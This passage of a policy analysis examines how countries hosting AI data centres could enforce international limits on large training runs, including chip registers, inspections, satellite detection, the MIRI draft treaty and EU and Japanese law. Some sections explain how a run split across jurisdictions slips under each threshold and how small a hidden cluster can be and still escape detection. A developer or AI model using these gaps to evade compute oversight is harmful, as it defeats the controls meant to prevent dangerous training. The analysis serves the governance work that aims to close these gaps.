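One proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the International AI Agency had not found compliant. A country that later complied could buy chips again. Only the five places that dominate the chip supply chain would need to take an active part. Japan is one of them, so unlike most other hosts, it would help decide the conditions it had to meet.

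Belfield expects a cut-off to hurt quickly because chips become outdated within years or even months. This is convincing for a country that wants to compete with the leading developers, but less so for enforcing a fixed limit, because an old chip can still contribute to a run of 10^25 FLOP. A haven that already had 10,000 H100s could host the Osaka run for as long as the chips worked.

MIRI's researchers think a halt has to reach every country but does not need every country to sign. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would control chips and chip-making equipment and deny both to countries outside it. Members could generally sell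 each other chips, but selling the equipment would need the agreement of every country on the coalition's executive council.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft would restrict outsiders' remote access to cloud computing. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, coalition members could impose sanctions and then use other means to disrupt the project. The coalition would therefore try to hold a government to the limits even if it refused to sign.

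Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. MIRI's researchers suggest that Taiwan could similarly accept the duties of an AI agreement without joining it, since its disputed status would complicate signing.

Belfield and MIRI disagree most about China. Belfield expects his proposed agency to consist of US allies, because of general rivalry with China, Chinese objections to US chip controls and fears of espionage. MIRI's researchers think no agreement is viable without both the US and China. They seem to be right about compute havens. Without China, the allies could limit what happens on their own territory, but the rules would not cover the second-largest host, which makes some of its own chips.

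Countries can also leave a treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing with the NPT in 2003. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the NPT has had limited success in restraining countries determined to defy it. A host that left a compute scheme would keep its data centres, but expiring licences would give the remaining members some control over the chips inside if the host could not disable the licensing mechanism.

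### How closely the rules have to match

Members of a scheme could adopt identical rules, or they could keep different rules and accept each other's decisions, which is called mutual recognition. They could also agree on a shared minimum that each country may exceed.

Suppose that Japan requires a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP and Canada only for runs above 10^26. (Both thresholds are invented.) A Brazilian developer plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Over 26 days, it does 9 × 10^24 in Osaka and the other 2.1 × 10^25 on about 23,000 H100s in Canada. Each part is below the local threshold, so if each country counts only the computation done on its own soil, the developer does not need a licence in either country.

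Splitting a run this way is becoming easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips and performed about as well. They acknowledge that a cap on each chip or device has the same weakness, because a developer can divide a large run into pieces below the cap.

With identical rules, Canada would use Japan's threshold, and the share of the run done in Canada would need a licence. But a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP split evenly between the two countries would still need no licence in either, because each half would fall below the threshold. To cover such a run, the two governments would also have to apply the threshold to the whole run and compare their records of the customer.

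Mutual recognition works badly in this example. If Japan accepts Canada's decisions, the developer only has to satisfy Canada, which doesn't require a licence for a run of this size. Japan would in effect have adopted Canada's threshold for any run done partly in Canada. Japan could recognise only runs that Canadian officials had examined, but the developer would then need either a Japanese licence or a Canadian review that Canadian law doesn't require.

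Recognition is more useful for safety tests. Belfield points out that companies do not want to reformat the same information for a dozen governments or repeat evaluations that produce the same evidence. If Japan trusted Canada's testing, one set of results could serve both. He also describes a rival proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify whole countries, whereas the agency he proposes would monitor companies and sites. Certifying countries could give members a reason to trust each other's decisions.

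Under a shared minimum, Japan and Canada might agree that operators must report any run above 10^25 FLOP in total and that any run above 10^26 needs a licence. Japan could keep its stricter licensing rule. If a developer split a run between Osaka and Canada, Japan would learn about the whole run and could refuse the part in Osaka, but the developer could then lawfully move everything to Canada.

A shared minimum is probably enough for reporting, and it should be the easiest option to negotiate because countries can keep any stricter laws. A ban, however, only works if it is part of the minimum, because developers can otherwise move to whichever member allows the largest runs.

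### Checking a host's sites

Checking a declared site mostly requires access for inspectors. They can count chips, install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether it does what the developer claimed. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors still have doubts, the operator can cut power to the whole building and inspectors can verify that it stays off.

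Some checks can be done remotely. Belfield describes a system in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The response time also helps to show whether the chip is at its registered location.

New chips need to be tracked in a register from the factory to the data centre. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one. This would place little burden on most host countries, because the companies would do the reporting.

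Finding undeclared sites is the hardest part. Satellites detect them mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, although the building could be as small as 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites are harder to spot. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

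Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW), assuming that nobody is hiding anything. This limit applies only to finding undeclared sites. Inspectors can still check a smaller site once they know about it, and a register can still track the chips delivered to it.

The evidence for the figure is also thin. It comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. The largest site it missed used 3.2 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere between about 3 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than public researchers can.

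Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that even a thorough search of ownership records would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

A host's cooperation would make smaller data centres much easier to find. Satellites do not need the host's permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and inspectors need local utilities to share power records. Those records are not enough to identify a data centre, because paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use large amounts of electricity around the clock. Local officials can check the power records against building permits and sales records, and employees can report a site that their employer has not declared.

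### Which hosts have to be included

How much an undetected site matters depends on the limit a scheme sets. Like the Osaka example, the table assumes that H100s run at 40 per cent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Size of site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 9 to 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 9 to 10 months |
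| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be fairly practical to enforce. A site just too small for satellites to find would need most of a year to reach it, which leaves time for an employee to disclose the run or for officials to notice the power use. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP, and the same site would need almost eight years to reach that limit. But a higher limit would permit much more capable models.

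A scheme with a limit of 10^26 operations would need the participation of every host country that has, or could soon have, a site well above 10,000 H100-equivalents. These include the United States and China, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) if its planned campus opens. Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom probably qualify too, despite their small shares of AI compute, because 10,000 H100-equivalents is only about 0.05 per cent of the world total. A country with 1 per cent could fill 20 such sites.

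Some host countries are close to the threshold. Abu Dhabi's existing sovereign cloud has about 4,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to between 8,000 and 10,000 H100s if each chip counts as 2 to 2.5 H100s. Other countries could stay out of such a scheme for now. SK Telecom's cluster of about 1,500 chips would take more than five years to reach 10^26 FLOP, even if they were all H100s. A country with no larger cluster would hardly matter to the scheme today, although one big shipment of chips could change that.

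Under the MIRI draft, a country with 1,500 H100s would matter a great deal, because those chips could reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP in 19 days. Almost every host with a modest AI cluster would have to take part, or the coalition would have to stop it from using its chips. This is why the draft sets its registration threshold as low as 16 H100-equivalents. The draft calculates that a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the ban, even with faster 8-bit arithmetic. It also acknowledges that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

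It is not possible to tell from public data exactly which countries fall below each line, because researchers have traced only a minority of the world's chips to a specific building. A register would probably have to come before a final list of essential members.

### Objections and replies

The list of essential hosts would also grow over time. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in about two years a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites would probably miss, could do what takes 10,000 today.

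Al Ramiah and colleagues would let regulators lower the threshold quickly, based on tests of what models can do with less compute. This would keep the rule relevant but make it harder to enforce, because it would cover smaller sites. MIRI's researchers would instead restrict research on better algorithms so that the threshold falls more slowly. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute would otherwise stop working. Host countries would then have a sixth duty, to check what some of their scientists were working on. This may be the most unwelcome of the six, and few democracies seem likely to accept it soon.

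Companies would worry that inspections could expose trade secrets. The US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. Belfield would therefore limit visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks only for tampering with the remote monitoring.

MIRI's inspectors would need to see much more, because they must confirm that a run used only approved methods. The draft would have them read code and data under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and forbid them to take away data or storage devices. These precautions would make files harder to copy, but inspectors could still remember useful ideas. A Japanese developer might reasonably object to showing its methods to officials from the two countries where its strongest competitors are based.

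Sovereignty is a harder problem, especially under the MIRI draft. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, each with a veto, and other countries would join its discussions only by invitation. MIRI's researchers reply that these two countries lead in AI, that a small council can act quickly, and that other powerful states could negotiate for a seat. These reasons might appeal to Washington and Beijing, but they offer little to Japan or Germany. The researchers also see an advantage in keeping chips in a few known places, where they are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, but this means a host would in effect be making its own data centres easier to attack.

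They respond separately to the worry that chip tracking and monitoring would help authoritarian governments. They argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be worse. They would also limit the scheme's powers and make its work transparent. That is a reasonable answer about the power of governments over their citizens, but it doesn't address the power of chip-controlling states over everyone else.

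Belfield addresses that second problem. He expects critics to say that the Secure Chips Agreement, like the NPT, would unfairly divide countries into those that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not, and he names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as importers that might resent it. He replies that existing export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, whereas the agreement would give it a way to regain access. This reply works for China, but for a host that can already buy the chips, the agreement would mainly add a condition to its existing access, so its government would want to know what it gets in return.

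## How Europe regulates AI and what it could accept

The European Union (EU) already has a training-compute threshold in law, but most of the host duties in a compute scheme would need new European law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Those duties apply when a company offers a model in the EU, wherever the chips are. A company that trains a model in Germany and sells it only in Brazil has almost no duties under the Act. New law on hosting would come at a time when European governments want more data centres and less foreign control over them.

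### The threshold in the AI Act

The Act's threshold applies to general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Systemic risk is the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

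Because this is only a presumption, a developer can argue that its model is exceptionally harmless for its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. As algorithms improve, it can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that is much quicker to adopt than a new law.

The 30-day run in Osaka would pass the EU threshold about a day before it finished. If the Brazilian developer wanted to sell the model in France, it would have to notify the Commission, even though neither the developer nor the data centre is in Europe. Splitting the run between Japan and Canada would not remove this duty, because the Act counts all the computation that went into the model. The EU thus avoids the problem of hosts that each see only part of a run, but it relies on the developer to report the total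 honestly.

A developer whose model poses a systemic risk has four main duties. It must test the model, which includes having people deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to protect infrastructure is the closest the Act comes to regulating the data centre, but it falls on the developer, who would presumably pass it on to the operator by contract.

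These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, including a record of the computing power used in training. It can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, though losing the European market might cost it more. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

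The EU has relaxed other parts of the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* describes an agreement to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, those with a potential impact on safety or fundamental rights, until December 2027 or August 2028. The EU kept the compute threshold, which suggests that European governments still support it. But keeping the threshold was easier, because it affects a small number of developers, most of them American or Chinese, while the high-risk rules burden many European businesses.

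### Training that the Act does not cover

Suppose the Brazilian developer rents its 10,000 H100s in Frankfurt instead of Osaka and offers the finished model only in Brazil. The AI Act exempts research and development that takes place before a model goes on the EU market. This model would never go on that market, so the developer would not need to tell anyone in Germany or Brussels about the training run.

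A company that keeps its model to itself could also fall outside the Act. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, a model that a company uses only for internal processes is not on the market, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model to speed up its own research might try to rely on this. Both gaps are serious for a scheme meant to prevent dangerous training runs, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

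### The five host duties in EU law

| Host duty | What EU law already provides | What a compute scheme would need |
|---|---|---|
| Register sites and chips | Large data centres report their location and energy use | An extension to cover chips |
| Identify large customers | No general duty for operators | New law |
| Report or license large training runs | Developers report models above 10^25 FLOP that they offer in the EU | An extension to cover other runs, and new law for licences |
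| Admit inspectors | The Commission can evaluate models but cannot inspect sites for this purpose | New law |
| Enforce a cap or halt | The Commission can have a model taken off the market | New law, with national enforcement |

The site register is the most advanced of the five. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report to an EU database every year, with an exemption for defence. That is enough power for about 500 H100-equivalents, at roughly 10 MW per 10,000. The duty covers sites a twentieth of the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

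The reports cover things like floor area, electricity, water and waste heat. They do not list AI chips, so a site full of H100s can look much like one full of email servers. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill now before the European Parliament, would have the Commission monitor how much computing capacity is available in the EU. The draft's monitoring article does not require operators to declare anything. Lawmakers could add a duty to report AI chips there, where it would fit better than in a law about saving energy.

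Europe would have to create customer checks for cloud companies almost from scratch. EU cybersecurity law already covers these companies, but it deals with how well they protect their systems and contains little about who rents from them. European banks already have to identify their customers under money-laundering law, so the idea would be familiar.

The simplest change for training runs would be to require notification of any run above 10^25 FLOP on EU territory, wherever the developer means to sell the model. Lawmakers would have to narrow the exemption for research and development, and European universities and companies would probably object. Requiring a licence would be a much larger step, because anyone may now start a run of any size and deal with the Commission afterwards.

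The cloud bill would require cloud companies that want to sell more sensitive services to governments to give auditors access to "all relevant data and premises", including in some data centres. The auditors would be private firms that the cloud company chooses and pays. They would check ownership and security, but not what AI models customers train.

Nuclear energy offers a better precedent for inspections. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 lets European Commission inspectors check civil nuclear material in the member states. Under an agreement in force since 1977, they work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in most of those states. European governments have accepted international inspectors at sensitive commercial sites, but under a treaty written for the purpose and with European inspectors involved.

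A halt to training is furthest from current law. Withdrawing a model from sale does not stop the training of its successor, and no EU body can order a data centre to end a lawful training run. Even under a new law, national officials would almost certainly be the ones to enter the building or have its electricity cut off.

### Brussels and the member states

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The cloud bill rests on the EU's powers over the internal market and industrial competitiveness. Under the bill, each government would still assess which of its public services need the most protection, with guidance from the Commission. National and local authorities grant building permits, and national governments issue export licences for chips and chip-making machines, though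 they work from a common EU list.

A compute scheme would involve powers on both sides of this division. The EU could probably negotiate rules for reporting models, because it already has common rules on them. It would have a weaker claim to negotiate inspections of a site also used for military work, or the power to shut one down. An agreement covering all five host duties would therefore probably need the signatures of the EU and its 27 members, and one reluctant parliament could delay it for years.

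If the other governments in a scheme tried to save time by approaching only the EU countries with large AI sites, the EU would have good reason to resist, as it did when the United States divided its members in January 2025. The AI diffusion rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, sorted countries into groups with different access to US chips. According to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara, 2026), many EU members were in the most trusted group, while others, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, faced stricter licensing. EU leaders feared that this would undermine the single market, in which goods and services are supposed to move freely.

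The Trump administration withdrew the rule a few months later, but the objection would apply equally to a compute scheme. If France had to license large runs and Portugal did not, a developer could move its work to Portugal without leaving the single market. One rule for all EU members is therefore the natural starting point, even though most have too few chips to matter to the scheme today.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

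The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 as the main part of a "technology sovereignty" package, which also includes a revision of the EU's chip law and a strategy for open-source software. The proposal aims to increase computing capacity in Europe and reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. The Commission says that EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign companies hold over 70 per cent of the market.

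At a press conference on the package, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, as Chavez reports. The bill's main answer is to sort cloud services for the public sector into four "Union assurance levels". Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out the requirements:

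- Level 1 is compulsory for almost every cloud company that serves a public body. It must keep its infrastructure and customer data in the EU. A foreign-controlled company must also guarantee that it does not have to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government.
- Level 2 requires the staff who run the service to be in the EU as well. Foreign-controlled companies must take measures to keep foreign governments away from customer data and to avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
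- Level 3 requires European ownership and control, unless the Commission has recognised the owner's home country as safe.
- Level 4 allows no such exception, and the company must also have effective control over all of its software.

Companies would assess themselves for level 1, and independent auditors would assess them for the higher levels. Each government would decide which of its activities need level 2 or above, and the Commission expects that most public services will not need level 3 or 4.

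To qualify a country's companies for level 3, the Commission would have to find that the country meets six conditions. Two of these are that it has no measures to force a cloud company to degrade or interrupt its service, and that its data-protection rules satisfy the EU. The United States would have trouble with the first because of its sanctions and export-control powers. Chavez also notes that Virkkunen named the CLOUD Act as an obstacle for American companies seeking the strictest levels.

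These rules would affect which compute schemes Europe could join. Suppose Washington ordered every cloud company using American chips to cut off any customer that exceeded a training limit. A company at level 2 or above is supposed to protect its European customers from such orders. However, the bill's conditions for recognising a foreign country exempt restrictive measures that are legitimate under EU or national law, so the conflict would largely disappear if the EU wrote the same training limit into its own law. The bill therefore seems compatible with a compute scheme that European authorities apply, but much less so with one that Washington applies on European soil.

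Parliament's two rapporteurs, the members who lead its work on the bill, presented their draft report on 11 November 2026. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) notes that this is not yet Parliament's final position. Parliament must still adopt one and then agree on a text with the Council, which represents the national governments. The Commission's budget plan assumes a start-up period from 2028 to 2030.

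The rapporteurs want a stricter and more uniform law. They say the Commission's version could lead to "label shopping", in which companies seek approval from the most lenient country. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* says the rapporteurs would replace much of the member states' discretion with a fixed list of sectors and levels. They would also require private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and transport, to assess whether their most important activities need level 2 or above. If member states' governments accept this, Brussels will gain some authority over cloud security, which might make a later compute agreement easier to negotiate. But governments may well refuse, because the list would take decisions away from them.

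*Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that several European organisations support the bill, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Chavez doubts that the bill is worthwhile, because it could take years and billions of euros and still leave Europe within reach of US law. He acknowledges that ownership rules are one of the few tools Europe can use without American cooperation.

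### Faster building and the AI gigafactories

The same bill is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Countries where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", with most permits arranged in advance and a 12-month limit on the rest. The Commission could also name "strategic projects", which would be eligible for public support.

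Tripling Europe's capacity would probably not raise its share of world capacity. Synergy Research Group expects US capacity to double in three years. If it kept growing at that rate, it would more than triple in five years and grow fivefold in seven.

Faster permits may not shorten construction much either. The advance permits for acceleration zones do not cover the grid connection. Getting connected is a serious problem in Germany, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some developers are turning to Belgium because of the grid queue. Their estimate of 42 months for a German site also leaves out the initial land permits and planning, so faster decisions at that stage would not reduce it.

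Europe's plan for very large AI sites has moved slowly as well. In early 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. In June 2025 it received 76 non-binding expressions of interest from groups that might build one. That same month, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and by December it was running about 100,000 of them. The Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, which it later delayed. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, construction had not begun on any gigafactory by June 2026.

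A finished gigafactory would matter to almost any compute scheme. If each chip did the work of 2 to 2.5 H100s, the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Because the sites would receive public money, the EU and the host government could use the funding contracts to require the operator to list its chips, identify large customers and report large runs, without first passing a law covering every private data centre. This would be a practical way to test the first three host duties, and because of the delay, there may still be time to add them to the contracts.

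Publicly owned supercomputers could serve the same purpose sooner. Jupiter, at Jülich in western Germany, belongs to a joint body of the EU and participating countries. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. Under the cloud bill, the EU would also match the computing time that at least three member states pool for a "frontier AI priority project". Officials who allocate that time will know who the users are and how much computation they plan to do.

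### Differences between EU members

France is probably the most ambitious host in the EU. It has identified sites where companies can start building large AI data centres quickly, and the 1,000 MW campus planned with Emirati money would be far above any threshold a scheme might set. France also has a demanding standard for secure cloud services, SecNumCloud. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* identifies it as a model for the EU bill. A French government might accept strict rules for data centres, provided French or European officials enforced them.

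Germany's main difficulty is slow construction, so it would have reason to worry about any licence that added delay. Ireland has a large hyperscale market in Dublin and depends heavily on US technology companies for jobs and tax, so it might prefer a scheme that Washington supported. Finland ranks third in the ten-country model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues and could become a more important host if companies choose sites on economic grounds.

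The Netherlands matters more for ASML than for its data centres. The Dutch government decides whether to license exports of ASML's lithography machines, so Belfield's proposal needs the government's active participation. Germany has some of the same influence because the machines depend on parts from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. Calcara describes how successive US administrations pressed the Dutch to restrict sales to China, over ASML's opposition, and later sought controls on components.

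This experience has made the Dutch government wary. It has hesitated to join Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, and a US bill that would extend American restrictions to Dutch machines has angered allied governments, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The Netherlands could still support a compute scheme it helped to design. It has more bargaining power in such talks than its number of data centres suggests, and may expect something in return for using it.

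EU members also lack a clear common position on China, according to Calcara, whereas Washington openly treats it as a threat. A rule denying compute to China would therefore divide EU members. A safety rule that applied to every developer should be easier to agree on, since they could support it without settling their disagreement about China.

### The United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland

The United Kingdom is outside the EU and has no law like the AI Act. In July 2024 its government promised to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but as of September 2026 it had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, by agreement with the companies. The UK therefore has considerable expertise in judging whether models are dangerous, but it has no training-compute threshold.

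Unlike the EU, Britain could join a scheme without consulting 27 governments. A cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 proposed to put data centres of 1 MW and above under a regulator, which could become the basis of a site register. Britain is also in a weak position to compete for data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a grid connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. The British government would probably be reluctant to accept a licence that slowed building further, but reports on large runs would be little burden to it.

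Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends most single-market law to three countries outside the EU. The Commission marked its cloud bill as relevant to the area, as the EU did with the AI Act, but such laws apply in Norway only after a separate decision to adopt them. Norway is ahead of the EU in requiring data-centre operators to register with the national regulator, which its communications law has done since 2025.

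Switzerland is also outside the area. In February 2025 its government decided to amend existing laws and ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI rather than pass a general AI law. The country hosts one of the larger public AI systems in Europe, the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and could complete the Osaka run in about a month. A scheme agreed only with the EU would not cover Switzerland.

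Britain and Switzerland have an interest in how the EU treats foreign cloud companies. The European Commission says that it discussed its options with them, and with Japan, before it proposed the cloud bill. British and Swiss companies could qualify for level 3 if the Commission recognised their home countries. The EU could offer this recognition as a modest reward to neighbours that adopt similar rules on compute, but the bill does not make adopting such rules a condition of recognition.

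### What Europe could accept

Europe is arguably the natural partner for a compute scheme. It has a compute threshold in force, officials who can enforce it and a record of regulating large foreign companies. It also has little to lose at present, because the EU has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and a cap on the largest training runs would mainly affect American and Chinese developers. A common limit might help European companies, which cannot yet afford the biggest runs.

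The AI Act shows that Europe is willing to regulate products that mostly come from abroad, but not that European governments would restrict data centres on their own territory, especially ones they are about to subsidise. If the gigafactories and the French campus open, Europe will have more to lose from a cap and could become less willing to accept one.

Control is even more sensitive. After the June 2026 order cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, a Commission spokesperson said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", CEPA reports. A scheme that let the US government switch off chips in Frankfurt would confirm the fear that the cloud bill is meant to address. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve even fairly small runs in Europe. It is hard to imagine the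 EU agreeing to that.

European officials know that Europe still depends on American technology. According to Calcara, Europe has promised to buy large quantities of US AI chips, partly to avoid higher tariffs. Chavez reports that EU officials supported the idea of a channel for trusted partners to regain access to American models, and he takes this as a sign that the officials want reliable access more than independence. If he is right, they would greatly value a binding promise of chip supplies.

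The EU could probably agree within a few years to report chips and large training runs, because the reporting would build on existing duties and European officials would handle the information. Customer checks might follow if US cloud companies had to make them at home too. Inspections seem possible on the Euratom model, with European inspectors taking part. The EU might accept a halt, but only if a European authority ordered it and American developers were bound by the same limit.

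None of this would be quick. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect more than five years later. Governments that want European chip reporting before 2030 would do better to seek it through the cloud bill and the gigafactory contracts than to wait for a treaty.

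## How Japan regulates AI and what it could accept

Japan regulates AI much more lightly than the EU. Its main AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, has no training-compute threshold and no penalties. Its laws on foreign trade are stricter and come closer to what a compute scheme would need. They are also relevant to newspaper reports from 2025 that a Chinese company was renting chips near Osaka that it could not buy at home.

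### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. In the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), most of the articles give tasks to the government, such as funding research and training workers. Article 12 directs the government to expand large computing facilities and share them with researchers and companies, so it aims to increase compute rather than control it.

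The only real obligation on companies is in Article 7, which requires any business that develops, sells or uses AI to cooperate with the government's measures. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that, according to discussions in parliament, this should apply to foreign companies too. The US cloud company in the Osaka example would therefore have to cooperate, but officials could not fine it under the Act if it refused.

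The government can do three main things under the Act:

- write guidelines for AI that follow international norms
- study cases in which AI harms people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice
- ask companies for help through a new headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all the other ministers join

Officials could use these powers to ask an operator how many chips it has or how large a customer's training run was. An operator that valued its relations with the ministry would probably answer, but a foreign operator with less at stake in Japan might not.

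The lack of penalties was a deliberate choice. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that in early 2024 the government signalled that it preferred strong regulation. By February 2025 the government's advisory panel was more worried that Japan was falling behind in AI use and investment. The panel recommended new legal limits only where companies' voluntary efforts were unlikely to be enough. Existing laws on crime, copyright and personal data still apply, with their own penalties. Those laws are a reasonable way to deal with fraud or leaked data, but no existing law deals with the danger of a very large training run.

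The Cabinet adopted the first basic plan under the Act in December 2025, with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The plan can set priorities for ministries, but new duties for companies would need legislation. The Act requires the government to review the law in light of international trends, and an agreement on compute would be a good reason to do so.

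### The Hiroshima Process

Japan's main contribution to international AI rules, the Hiroshima AI Process, is also voluntary. Japan launched it in May 2023 while chairing the G7 group of rich democracies. That October, the G7 published a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include testing models for serious risks, sharing information about incidents and protecting models against theft.

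In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including large American and Japanese companies.

The framework's questionnaire covers a company's general practices, not individual training runs. The Brazilian developer in Osaka could fill it in and describe its safety tests without mentioning how many FLOP it had used or which country hosted the chips. It could also ignore the questionnaire.

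The G7 could add questions about a developer's largest run and where it took place. This would be an easy first step towards the third host duty, and Japan would be the obvious country to propose it. The questions could also reach hosts outside the G7, since about 50 countries, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process. But voluntary answers would reveal little about developers with something to hide.

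### Japan's trade and economic-security laws

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 is much tougher. Companies need the economy ministry's permission to export listed goods or pass listed technology to foreigners, and people who break the rules can go to prison. Japan used this law in 2023 to restrict exports of chip-making equipment.

The ordinary export rules are poorly suited to remote access. A chip in Osaka does not leave Japan when a foreign customer rents it. The customer gets the results of the chip's calculations, not the technology to make or operate it.

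Another power in the Act may fit better. Ministers can require permission for services that residents of Japan provide to non-residents, if this is necessary to honour a treaty or support international efforts for peace. Japan used this power in 2022 to restrict accounting and management consulting for Russian clients. If Japan signed a compute treaty, the government might be able to use it to require permission for large compute rentals to foreign customers, without a new AI law.

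This power covers only dealings between residents and non-residents, so a Japanese developer could still rent as much compute as it liked. A foreign customer might also avoid it by buying through a company in Tokyo.

The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 mostly authorises subsidies for supplying products the government considers critical, including semiconductors and cloud software. In 2024 the economy ministry promised Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, up to ¥50.1 billion for AI computing capacity. Companies that receive such support have to submit plans and report on their progress. The ministry could also ask them to list their chips and large customers, much as the EU could with its gigafactories.

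### The five host duties in Japan

| Host duty | Position in Japanese law | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Register sites and chips | Extendable: large energy users report their consumption, but not their chips | A wider reporting duty, or conditions on subsidies |
| Identify large customers | Absent as a general duty | New law, or foreign-trade rules for foreign customers |
| Report or license large training runs | Absent: the Hiroshima framework is voluntary | New law, or foreign-trade permits for foreign customers |
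| Admit inspectors | Extendable at best: officials can inspect companies under foreign-trade law | New law for compute inspections |
| Enforce a cap or halt | Absent for lawful training | New law |

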